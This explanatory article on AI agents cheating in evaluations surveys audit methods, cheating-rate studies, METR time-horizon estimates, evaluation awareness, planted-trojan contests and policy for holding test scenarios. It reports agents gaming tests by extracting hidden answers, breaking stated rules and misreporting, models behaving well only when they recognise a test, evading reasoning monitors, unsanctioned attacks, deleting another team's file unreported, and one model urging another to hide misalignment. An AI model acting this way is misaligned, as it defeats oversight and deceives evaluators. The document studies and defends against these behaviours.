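An evaluator usually can't retrain a commercial AI model but can record everything an agent does during a test. This transcript contains the task instructions, the agent's messages and commands, the output of its tools and sometimes its written reasoning.

Transcripts are difficult to audit because they are long. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its hacking tests, many of them longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 40 minutes to read 10,000 words, and more than 4,000 hours to read 6,390 transcripts of that length. Transcripts of newer tests can run to hundreds of pages, according to *Transect* (2026), which describes an AISI tool for navigating them.

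CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which models do the first reading:

1. The evaluator writes a rubric for each benchmark. It lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and has a category for anything else.
2. A reviewer model receives the rubric, the transcript, the agent's score and the intended solution.
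3. For each suspected case, it returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. Three different models review every transcript, and the system reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

People then check the reported cases. CAISI began by making its reviewers deliberately over-sensitive, for example by asking them to report every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Staff read the reported passages, stored their verdicts for later testing and tightened the rubric. Disagreements between reviewers helped staff find unclear rules. Giving reviewers the intended solution also helped, because flags in hacking tasks are hidden in many ways and a reviewer without the solution often mistook an honest discovery for a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) also used an over-sensitive reviewer, which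 was told to answer "cheating" whenever it was unsure.

Over-sensitive reviewers make sense because cheating may be rare and a person can correct a false alarm, but nobody sees a missed case. Suppose agents cheat in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a reviewer flags 90% of those runs along with 10% of the honest ones. It flags 18 cheated runs and 98 honest ones, so a person has to read 116 transcripts instead of 1,000. Without that person's review, 84% of the accusations would be false.

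Real reviewers can be less accurate than this. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) compared two models' judgements with human judgements on whether an agent had accessed the ground truth. GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the cases that people confirmed and 16% of the clean transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42% and 5%, respectively. Flagging a transcript if either model did caught 75% of the cases, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Averaging the two grades and rounding down caught only 39%, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. Averaging is therefore reasonable for confirming a suspected case, but it misses too many cases to be a good way to search for them. The human graders could see the models' output, so these figures may overstate the models' accuracy.

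### Why estimates of cheating differ a hundredfold

CAISI, AISI and the security company Dreadnode have all measured cheating in hacking tests. Hamin and Edelman report CAISI's results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows the cheating rates in a chart, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the numbers. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report Dreadnode's results in *Every Model Cheats*.

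| | CAISI (2025) | AISI (July 2026) | Dreadnode (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5 and older ones | Five, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 from seven developers |
| Runs | Varied by model | 475 per model | 1,518, of which 506 had no rule against cheating |
| What counts | Cheating that led to a successful solution | Any attempt to cheat | Any attempt to cheat |
| Result | 0.3% of runs on Cybench | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs | 33.0% of runs and 37.1% of passes without a rule |

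Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model once on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, under three sets of instructions. A model reviewed every transcript, and a program searched each one for suspicious commands and search terms. Where the two disagreed, the model reviewed the transcript again, and a person settled the remaining cases.

The studies' cheating rates differ partly because they use different denominators. In the 506 Dreadnode runs without a rule against cheating, agents passed 210 times and cheated in 78 of those passes, which is 37.1% of passes but 15.4% of runs. CAISI divides by all runs, so its 0.3% should be compared with the 15.4%. An earlier audit that Kouremetis and colleagues cite found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, which is directly comparable with their 37.1%.

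The definitions of cheating also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues count a pass as cheated if the agent searched for the original contest or a walkthrough at any point, even if it found nothing useful. CAISI counts only cheating that directly produced the solution, and it calls its figures lower bounds. CAISI's figure was 4.8% on its own version of CVE-Bench, where agents could crash a server without using the intended vulnerability. The rate therefore depends heavily on which shortcuts a benchmark leaves open.

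Agents could reach the internet in both studies, but only Dreadnode gave them dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages. CAISI's agents had to use their coding tools. Easy searching probably made a large difference, since 161 of Dreadnode's 167 runs with cheating attempts involved the web.

Newer models may also cheat more often than those CAISI tested. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model in both the CAISI and Dreadnode studies, didn't cheat on Cybench in either. But AISI and Dreadnode both found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

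Three models appear in both the AISI and Dreadnode studies, which makes it possible to compare their rates directly. The table shows the share of runs with an attempt to cheat:

| Model | Dreadnode, no rule | Dreadnode, standard rule | Dreadnode, severe rule | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

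AISI's tasks come with rules, and its rates are much closer to Dreadnode's rates with rules than to those without. Rules may therefore explain much of the gap between AISI and Dreadnode, but they can't explain the gap between CAISI and Dreadnode, because CAISI had never told agents not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. The comparison between AISI and Dreadnode is rough, because AISI used different tasks and each Dreadnode figure in the table comes from only 23 runs.

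Two audits that measured cheating as a share of successful runs found fairly similar rates for Claude Opus 4.8. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a Cursor audit in which the model had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. In the Dreadnode runs without a rule, it cheated in 11 of 19 passes, or 58%.

These rates may soon be out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat.

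### Telling agents not to cheat

In its standard rule, Dreadnode told agents to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the flag or a solution. In its severe rule, it listed the prohibited actions, said the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Cheated passes | Pass rate | Honest solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
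| Standard | 18.6% | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

When agents had no rule against cheating, their pass rate was 15 points higher than their honest solve rate, and Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to cheating. This overstates the inflation, because agents could have honestly solved many of the tasks they cheated on. When told not to cheat, they solved about 35% of all tasks honestly, so cheating probably inflated the score by closer to 6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. Without a rule, it passed 19 tasks but solved only 8 of them honestly, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as a score inflated 2.4 times. With the standard rule, it solved 20 honestly.

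Under the severe rule, eight models still had at least one cheated pass. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which an agent searched the test machine for the answer rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

The severe rule combined a list of prohibitions with a threat, so the study can't separate their effects. *Truthgate* (2026) tested a warning alone, telling agents that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript and check for cheating. On 60 tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Claude Sonnet cheated on 22 without the warning and 8 with it. A warning can also give agents a reason to study the check, as happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

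In *CheatBench* (2026), reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Evaluators should still state the rules, because doing so takes almost no effort and makes the audit easier. CAISI's reviewers raised fewer false alarms once the task instructions were clear.

### What weak audits miss

The easiest audit is to ask the agent whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and called them wrong less than half the time. Some described a prohibited action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. *Truthgate* reports a much better result for Claude models on coding tasks, where the agent disclosed the cheating in its final report in all 46 cases that a person checked. Disclosing an action is easier than judging it, and the two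 studies used different tasks, so an evaluator can't assume a model's report will be complete in a new test.

Models' written reasoning is not reliable enough either. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. Some models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

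Reviewers can miss cheating even when they see the full transcript. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their model reviewer missed more cases in transcripts of over 100 messages, and the average transcript in the study had 111. They therefore added a program that searches for specific commands, such as one that reads a flag file, because a search works equally well at step 5 and step 200. But if neither the model nor the program flagged a run, no person had to read it. The model reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 contestants and had the second-lowest cheating rate. There is no sign that it favoured itself, but a second reviewer from another developer would have been a useful check.

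Submitted work can contain evidence that a transcript reviewer misses. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), in which agents wrote programs to solve logic problems, audited both the transcripts and the finished code. Each audit flagged four candidates, with only one in common, so the transcript audit alone would have missed three of the seven.

Evaluators also test their reviewers mostly on kinds of cheating they already know about. AISI checked its reviewer against examples that people had found, so the check doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses methods nobody has noticed. AISI also reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand. To the best of its knowledge, no model has improved any of those results by cheating.

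### A workable policy for agent tests

The log should contain the exact instructions, the versions of the model and the test environment, every command and its output, all network requests, any available reasoning and the submitted files. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds the grader's input, rubric and decision, which an auditor needs to detect grader gaming. The organiser must keep these logs where the contestant can't change them. The record should also include the reviewers' models, prompts and settings, because nobody can repeat the audit without them.

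Models should review every run, and people should read every flagged pass. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged passes. If agents cheated in a share r of those, and a reader notices cheating with probability u, then a sample of m transcripts shows none with probability

(1 − ru)ᵐ.

Mohl and colleagues calculate that a human reader who detects 80% of cases needs about 75 clean transcripts to rule out a rate of 5%. A model that detects only half of them needs about 120. To rule out a rate of 1%, the human reader would need about 370.

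Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks and the reviewers flag 60 of those passes. People read the 60 and a random 75 of the other 240. If the 75 are clean, undetected cheating probably affects fewer than 12 passes, or 2.4 points of the score. That is good enough for a rough estimate of ability, but not for ranking two agents that are one point apart. To rank them, people should read the passes on all tasks that only one of the two agents passed.

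A small sample of failed runs is also worth reading, because an agent can score too low for reasons unrelated to its ability. In AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts, one model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts, often by submitting the refusal as its answer. The pass rate alone would have understated the model's ability.

The organiser also has to decide what to do with a run once people have confirmed the cheating. The choice matters a great deal, as the 506 Dreadnode runs without a rule show:

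| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignore the cheating | 41.5% |
| Count cheated passes as failures | 26.1% |
| Drop the cheated passes | 30.8% |
| Drop every run with an attempt to cheat | 38.9% |

Dropping runs that involve cheating is acceptable when cheating is rare, as CAISI suggests. When cheating is common, dropping those runs lets agents influence which tasks count. For example, an agent that cheated on every task it found difficult would be scored only on the easy ones.

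A leaderboard should count a pass obtained by cheating as a failure. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced this rule in August 2026 for one benchmark in its coding index. The rule also covers solutions that an agent finds on the web. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports the share of attempts that lost their points under this rule.

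To estimate what a model can do, it is better to rerun the tasks on which the agent cheated, because it may also be able to solve them honestly. The evaluator should close the loophole, state the rule, and repeat every run that included a cheating attempt. This includes runs where the attempt failed, since the agent may have spent its time on the shortcut. If the agent cheats again, the rerun counts as a failure. The evaluator should publish the original pass rate, the corrected score and the cheating rate together.

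Contestants need a right of appeal because even good reviewers sometimes flag honest runs. The reviewer in *Truthgate* caught every cheat but wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. At that rate, an agent with 300 honest passes would lose about seven of them if nobody checked. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* announces a model reviewer for all passing runs and lets submitters challenge its findings. The developers also plan to publish the reviewer so that submitters can test their entries first. This would help honest teams find accidental violations, but a dishonest team could use it to practise evading the audit. Terminal-Bench could reduce that risk by keeping a second reviewer private and having people read a random sample of the runs that both reviewers pass.

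## What leakage means for safety evaluations

Developers usually run two kinds of safety test before releasing a model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. A propensity evaluation measures how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users or breaks rules to finish a task. Leakage distorts their results in opposite directions.

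In a capability evaluation, leaked answers raise the score, so the model looks more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. A propensity evaluation rarely has a secret answer, since any competent model can infer that it shouldn't blackmail an engineer. Instead, it leaks the fact that the situation is a test. A model that detects the test can behave well until it ends, which makes the model look safer than it is.

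### Why false reassurance is worse

Suppose a model breaks the rules in a share b of real tasks. If it recognises a share a of the test scenarios and behaves well in all of those, the measured rate is

(1 − a)b.

With b = 10% and a = 80%, the evaluator measures 2%. A developer that accepts anything below 5% would release the model.

Leakage that makes a model look too dangerous to release is more likely to be discovered than leakage that makes a model look safe. A developer loses money every week it holds a model back, so it has a stronger reason to reread the transcripts and look for leaked answers than it would if the model had passed. A false alarm is also easier to correct, because the developer can end the delay or remove the unnecessary safeguards once it finds the mistake. After false reassurance, the developer releases the model and may not discover the mistake until the model has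 caused harm.

The two errors also change differently as models improve. Leaked answers inflate a capability score less as the true success rate rises. The recognised share, a, probably grows, because better models notice more of the details that reveal a test.

Overstating a model's capability can still do harm, for example by hiding a later increase. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 called the hacking benchmark Cybench saturated, with pass rates near 100%, without an audit for cheating. Assuming that the model could do everything in the test was the cautious choice. But if leaks had raised an old model's score from 60% to 95%, and a new model could solve 95% without leaks, an evaluator comparing the two scores would see no change. People also learn to ignore real alarms after repeated false ones.

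Leakage is more serious when a test measures a capability that makes a system safer, because an inflated score then gives false reassurance. For example, developers use models to monitor other models, and a monitor that has seen the test cases will seem to catch more misbehaviour than it does in use. Evaluators therefore have to ask, for each test, whether a high score counts for or against release.

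Knowledge of the test can also lower a model's score. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might fail it on purpose, and would then look less able than it is. Another might break rules because it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt, which would make it look less safe than it is.

### Three estimates of one model's ability

The June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far cheating can distort a capability estimate. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by the hours a human expert would need, not by how long the agent works.

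METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates an agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid skilled people to do the task and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success as a function of task length. METR's staff, models and a keyword search flag suspicious runs, and several people check the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

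GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
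|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, how cheating is counted makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

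The results are so far apart because few tasks are long, and those few decide where the curve crosses 50%. A simplified example with two groups of tasks shows the effect. An agent solves 90% of one-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 45% of runs, cheats in 25% and fails in 30%. A logistic curve through the two points, with each doubling of task length as one step, gives these time horizons:

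| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 45% | 13 hours |
| Dropped | 45/75 = 60% | 30 hours |
| Success | 70% | 91 hours |

Cheating in a quarter of the long runs changes the result sevenfold. The last two time horizons are also longer than any task in the example, so they depend entirely on extrapolating the curve. METR has the same problem, because it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Dropping the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

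METR wrote that it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its usual method gives the model no credit for tasks that it cheated on but could have solved honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low. The 270-hour figure is also unreliable as an upper estimate, because an agent that copies the answer to a two-week task has not shown that it can do two weeks of work. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would be more informative than any of these estimates.

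METR still had to reach a conclusion, and it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was probably the best evidence it had, but cheating could also have distorted OpenAI's scores, and a trend can't help identify the first model that departs from it.

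### What METR did next

METR's later assessments relied less on the time horizon. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests, with ten business days of access and the model's reasoning visible. In November, METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one test, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it.

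Using several kinds of evidence protects against a leak in any one of them. But if the same model cheats in the same way on many of the benchmarks, 212 scores are much weaker evidence than they appear. The developer's information also has to come from people who know about the leaks and are willing to report them. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version.

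METR has also changed its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such a task has no hidden test to extract, and the staff would not judge a script that prints "passed" to be a useful design. However, a few people's opinions of a design are harder to turn into a time horizon than pass-or-fail results on a hundred tasks.

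### How behaviour tests leak

The simplest way for a safety test to leak is through published descriptions of its scenario. Researchers describe the test in a paper, journalists retell it, and the descriptions become training data. A model that later meets the scenario may recognise it and know what the researchers hoped to see. Searching the training data for the test's exact wording would miss most of these texts, because a news article can explain the whole scenario without quoting it.

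A developer can also train on cases like the test, perhaps to fix the behaviour the test revealed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases that closely resembled a test of fictional dilemmas improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though advising someone else is quite different from facing a dilemma.

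An evaluator who saw only the test score could easily have mistaken the narrow improvement for a change in the model's character. The separate audits served the same purpose as GSM1k did for arithmetic, but they are harder to build. Evaluators can't use human test-takers to check that two scenarios tempt a model equally, because the temptation may depend on what the model has already seen.

The third route is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This can happen even if the model has never seen the test before. For example, an agent may notice that the company in its instructions has no website, or that a file containing a password is suspiciously easy to find.

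Evaluators look for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, but it is hard to interpret a model's failure to mention being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautioned in its system card, its report on the model's safety tests, that the model might be aware of being tested without saying so. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in the same model. Both findings can be true, because Apollo's result is only relative to GPT-5.5.

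Test awareness that a model doesn't mention can affect results more than awareness it does mention. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 100 test runs and mentions in 20 others that it is being tested. If it never misbehaves when it knows it is being tested, the rate among the remaining 80 runs is 5%. If it also knew in another 30 runs but didn't mention it, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%, but the evaluator has to guess how many such runs there were.

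OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same behaviour by its predecessor.

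OpenAI's deployment simulation method gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. It takes real conversations with an earlier model and lets the new model respond instead, which avoids the invented companies and convenient passwords found in artificial tests. In a related result, Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks by OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, an evaluator needs about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and deployment simulation would probably miss much rarer behaviour. Outside evaluators also lack the real conversations this method needs.

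### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company built after the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite order. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. A supply-chain attack targets software or services that the victim depends on. In these hacking evaluations, a language model simulated the whole environment, so no action had real effects. AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such activity.

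These results don't show that OpenAI's test had leaked. The two tests used different scenarios, and a model can improve at one kind of restraint while getting worse at another. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-6 Astra to avoid what happened at Hugging Face, which would be sensible, but the training might have worked only in situations similar to that incident. Or GPT-6 Astra may have detected that AISI's test was a simulation and acted with less restraint because of it. Each explanation has different consequences for a release decision. Someone could distinguish between them by running both models on new variants of both tests that neither OpenAI's training staff nor the models have seen.

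Until then, the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the 0% violation rate. Even if the scenarios were completely new to the model, zero violations in 100 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

### Contests with a planted secret

Researchers who develop methods for finding hidden faults in models also have no ground truth to score against, because nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model has a hidden goal. Contest organisers therefore create the ground truth by planting faults themselves. In trojan detection, they train some networks to misbehave whenever the input contains a secret trigger, and contestants must tell these networks from clean ones or find the trigger. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it.

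Planting trojans gives the organiser an exact answer key, but it can leave traces that a naturally occurring fault would not. If the organiser trains the trojaned networks slightly longer than the clean ones, the trojaned networks' weights may be larger on average. A contestant could then use weight size to tell the two groups apart without detecting any trojans, much as contestants in KDD Cup 2008 could use patient ID numbers to predict which cases were cancer.

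Minder, Dumas and colleagues documented such traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied models that had been trained on a narrow subject, which is how organisers often plant a behaviour. They compared each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before and after this training. The difference showed what the training had been about, even on the first few words of unrelated text. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text resembling the training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the trace.

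Training data can reveal the secret more directly. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even where users would not want the result. Three of four teams found this objective. All three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The organisers had planted the objective using invented documents about the biases of reward models, and the training data included those documents. Searching the data is legitimate, and a developer could do it too, but a goal that arose by accident would probably not come with documents describing it. The exercise is therefore stronger evidence that auditors can find planted objectives than that they can find accidental ones.

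An inflated score for an auditing method is also dangerous, because it makes people trust a clean audit too much. Organisers can reduce the traces by giving the clean models an equally large but harmless change, with the same software and amount of training. Before launch, they can try to separate the two groups using only file sizes, dates and average weights. They can also plant faults using several techniques and reserve one technique for the final ranking, so that a method that has only learned the marks of the others does worse there. No control can make a planted goal fully equivalent to one that nobody intended.

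### Cheating as evidence about safety

Capability evaluators try to remove cheating from their scores, but cheating may be worth measuring for its own sake. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test material private to keep it out of training data.

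Gray Swan uses a broad definition. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, it covers tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table shows part of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

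| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. The difference between 4% and 50% is too large to come from one scenario or a few unclear instructions.

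There are good reasons to treat a high rate as a warning. The agent that deleted another team's file would do serious damage in a real company. Cawley quotes the argument that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

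On the other hand, cheating rates depend heavily on the circumstances. METR notes that a task's instructions and wording can change them, and a clear rule substantially reduced cheating in Dreadnode's hacking tests. An agent that looks up a walkthrough when nobody has forbidden it may be doing what a helpful assistant should do. According to The Next Web, all five models that AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, so knowing only that a model cheated is little help in comparing it with others.

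A low cheating rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Suppose half of all models would cheat in real work, and a test catches 60% of those models but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. A model that fails the test then has a 92% chance of being one that would cheat, and a model that passes still has a 30% chance. If the cheating models learn to recognise the test, so that it catches only 10% of them, the chance for a model that passes rises to 49%, close to the original 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the tracker, at 0.8%, but it also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it. The low rate may be a real improvement, but evidence from the model's ordinary use would be more convincing.

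METR draws a similar conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would presumably also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. In one reported incident, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. By this reasoning, both many visible faults and very few can be cause for concern. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell whether a model has improved or is hiding something, which METR says requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

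### Which remedies carry over

Secret and newly written tests remain useful because a model can't recognise a specific scenario it has never seen, but it can still recognise the style of a test. Evaluators should vary who writes the scenarios, how long they are and how the temptation to misbehave arises, and should include many cases where nothing is wrong. A model that behaves equally well in all of them is either well behaved or suspects that everything is a test, in which case it might also behave well in real use.

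Publishing a retired safety test weakens future tests more than publishing a retired mathematics test does. Old mathematics problems reveal little about new ones of a different kind, but models learn from old safety scenarios what safety tests look like. Instead of publishing the scenarios, an evaluator can show them to a few independent reviewers and publish the method, the number of runs and the error rates.

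Some remedies for leakage in capability tests spoil propensity tests. An agent that finds a canary string in its working folder can tell that it is being tested. A warning that a reviewer will read the transcript is useful in a test of skill, but in a test of how the model behaves unobserved, it changes the behavior being measured. Isolation is a harder compromise. An agent may notice that it can't reach the internet, but after the attack on Hugging Face, few evaluators would give a dangerous model an open connection just to make the test look realistic. Simulated services are safer, provided that evaluators check how often models recognize them as simulated.

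Transcript audits carry over well to safety evaluations, as long as developers don't train models against their written reasoning. Penalizing a model for writing about tests or forbidden plans may only teach it to stop writing about them, and the developer then loses one of its few signs of evaluation awareness. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models this way.

### Who should hold the scenarios

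A developer needs its own scenarios to find and fix faults during training. But a separate organization, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, should hold the tests used to decide whether to release the model, so that the staff who train it never see them. Competitions make the same division between public and private leaderboards.

The outside evaluator also has to limit how often it reports back. Suppose a model passes if it commits at most one violation in 100 independent scenarios. A model that misbehaves in 5% of cases has a 3.7% chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 such versions and releases any that passes, there is a 53% chance that at least one will pass, even if the developer hasn't cheated or seen any of the scenarios. The evaluator can prevent this by testing only the version intended for release, or by using new scenarios for each attempt and publishing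 the number of attempts.

The evaluator still has to send the scenarios to the developer's servers. METR requires providers of open models to retain no data from its private tasks, and the same condition makes sense here. The evaluator should also hold back some scenarios for later models. When it reports a failure, it should describe the kind of misbehaviour and share only a few full transcripts. The developer will probably train on these, so the evaluator has to replace those scenarios.

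The evaluator also needs the right to publish unwelcome results. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A contract could limit the developer's review to trade secrets and dangerous details, and let the evaluator disclose publicly when it has had to omit something.
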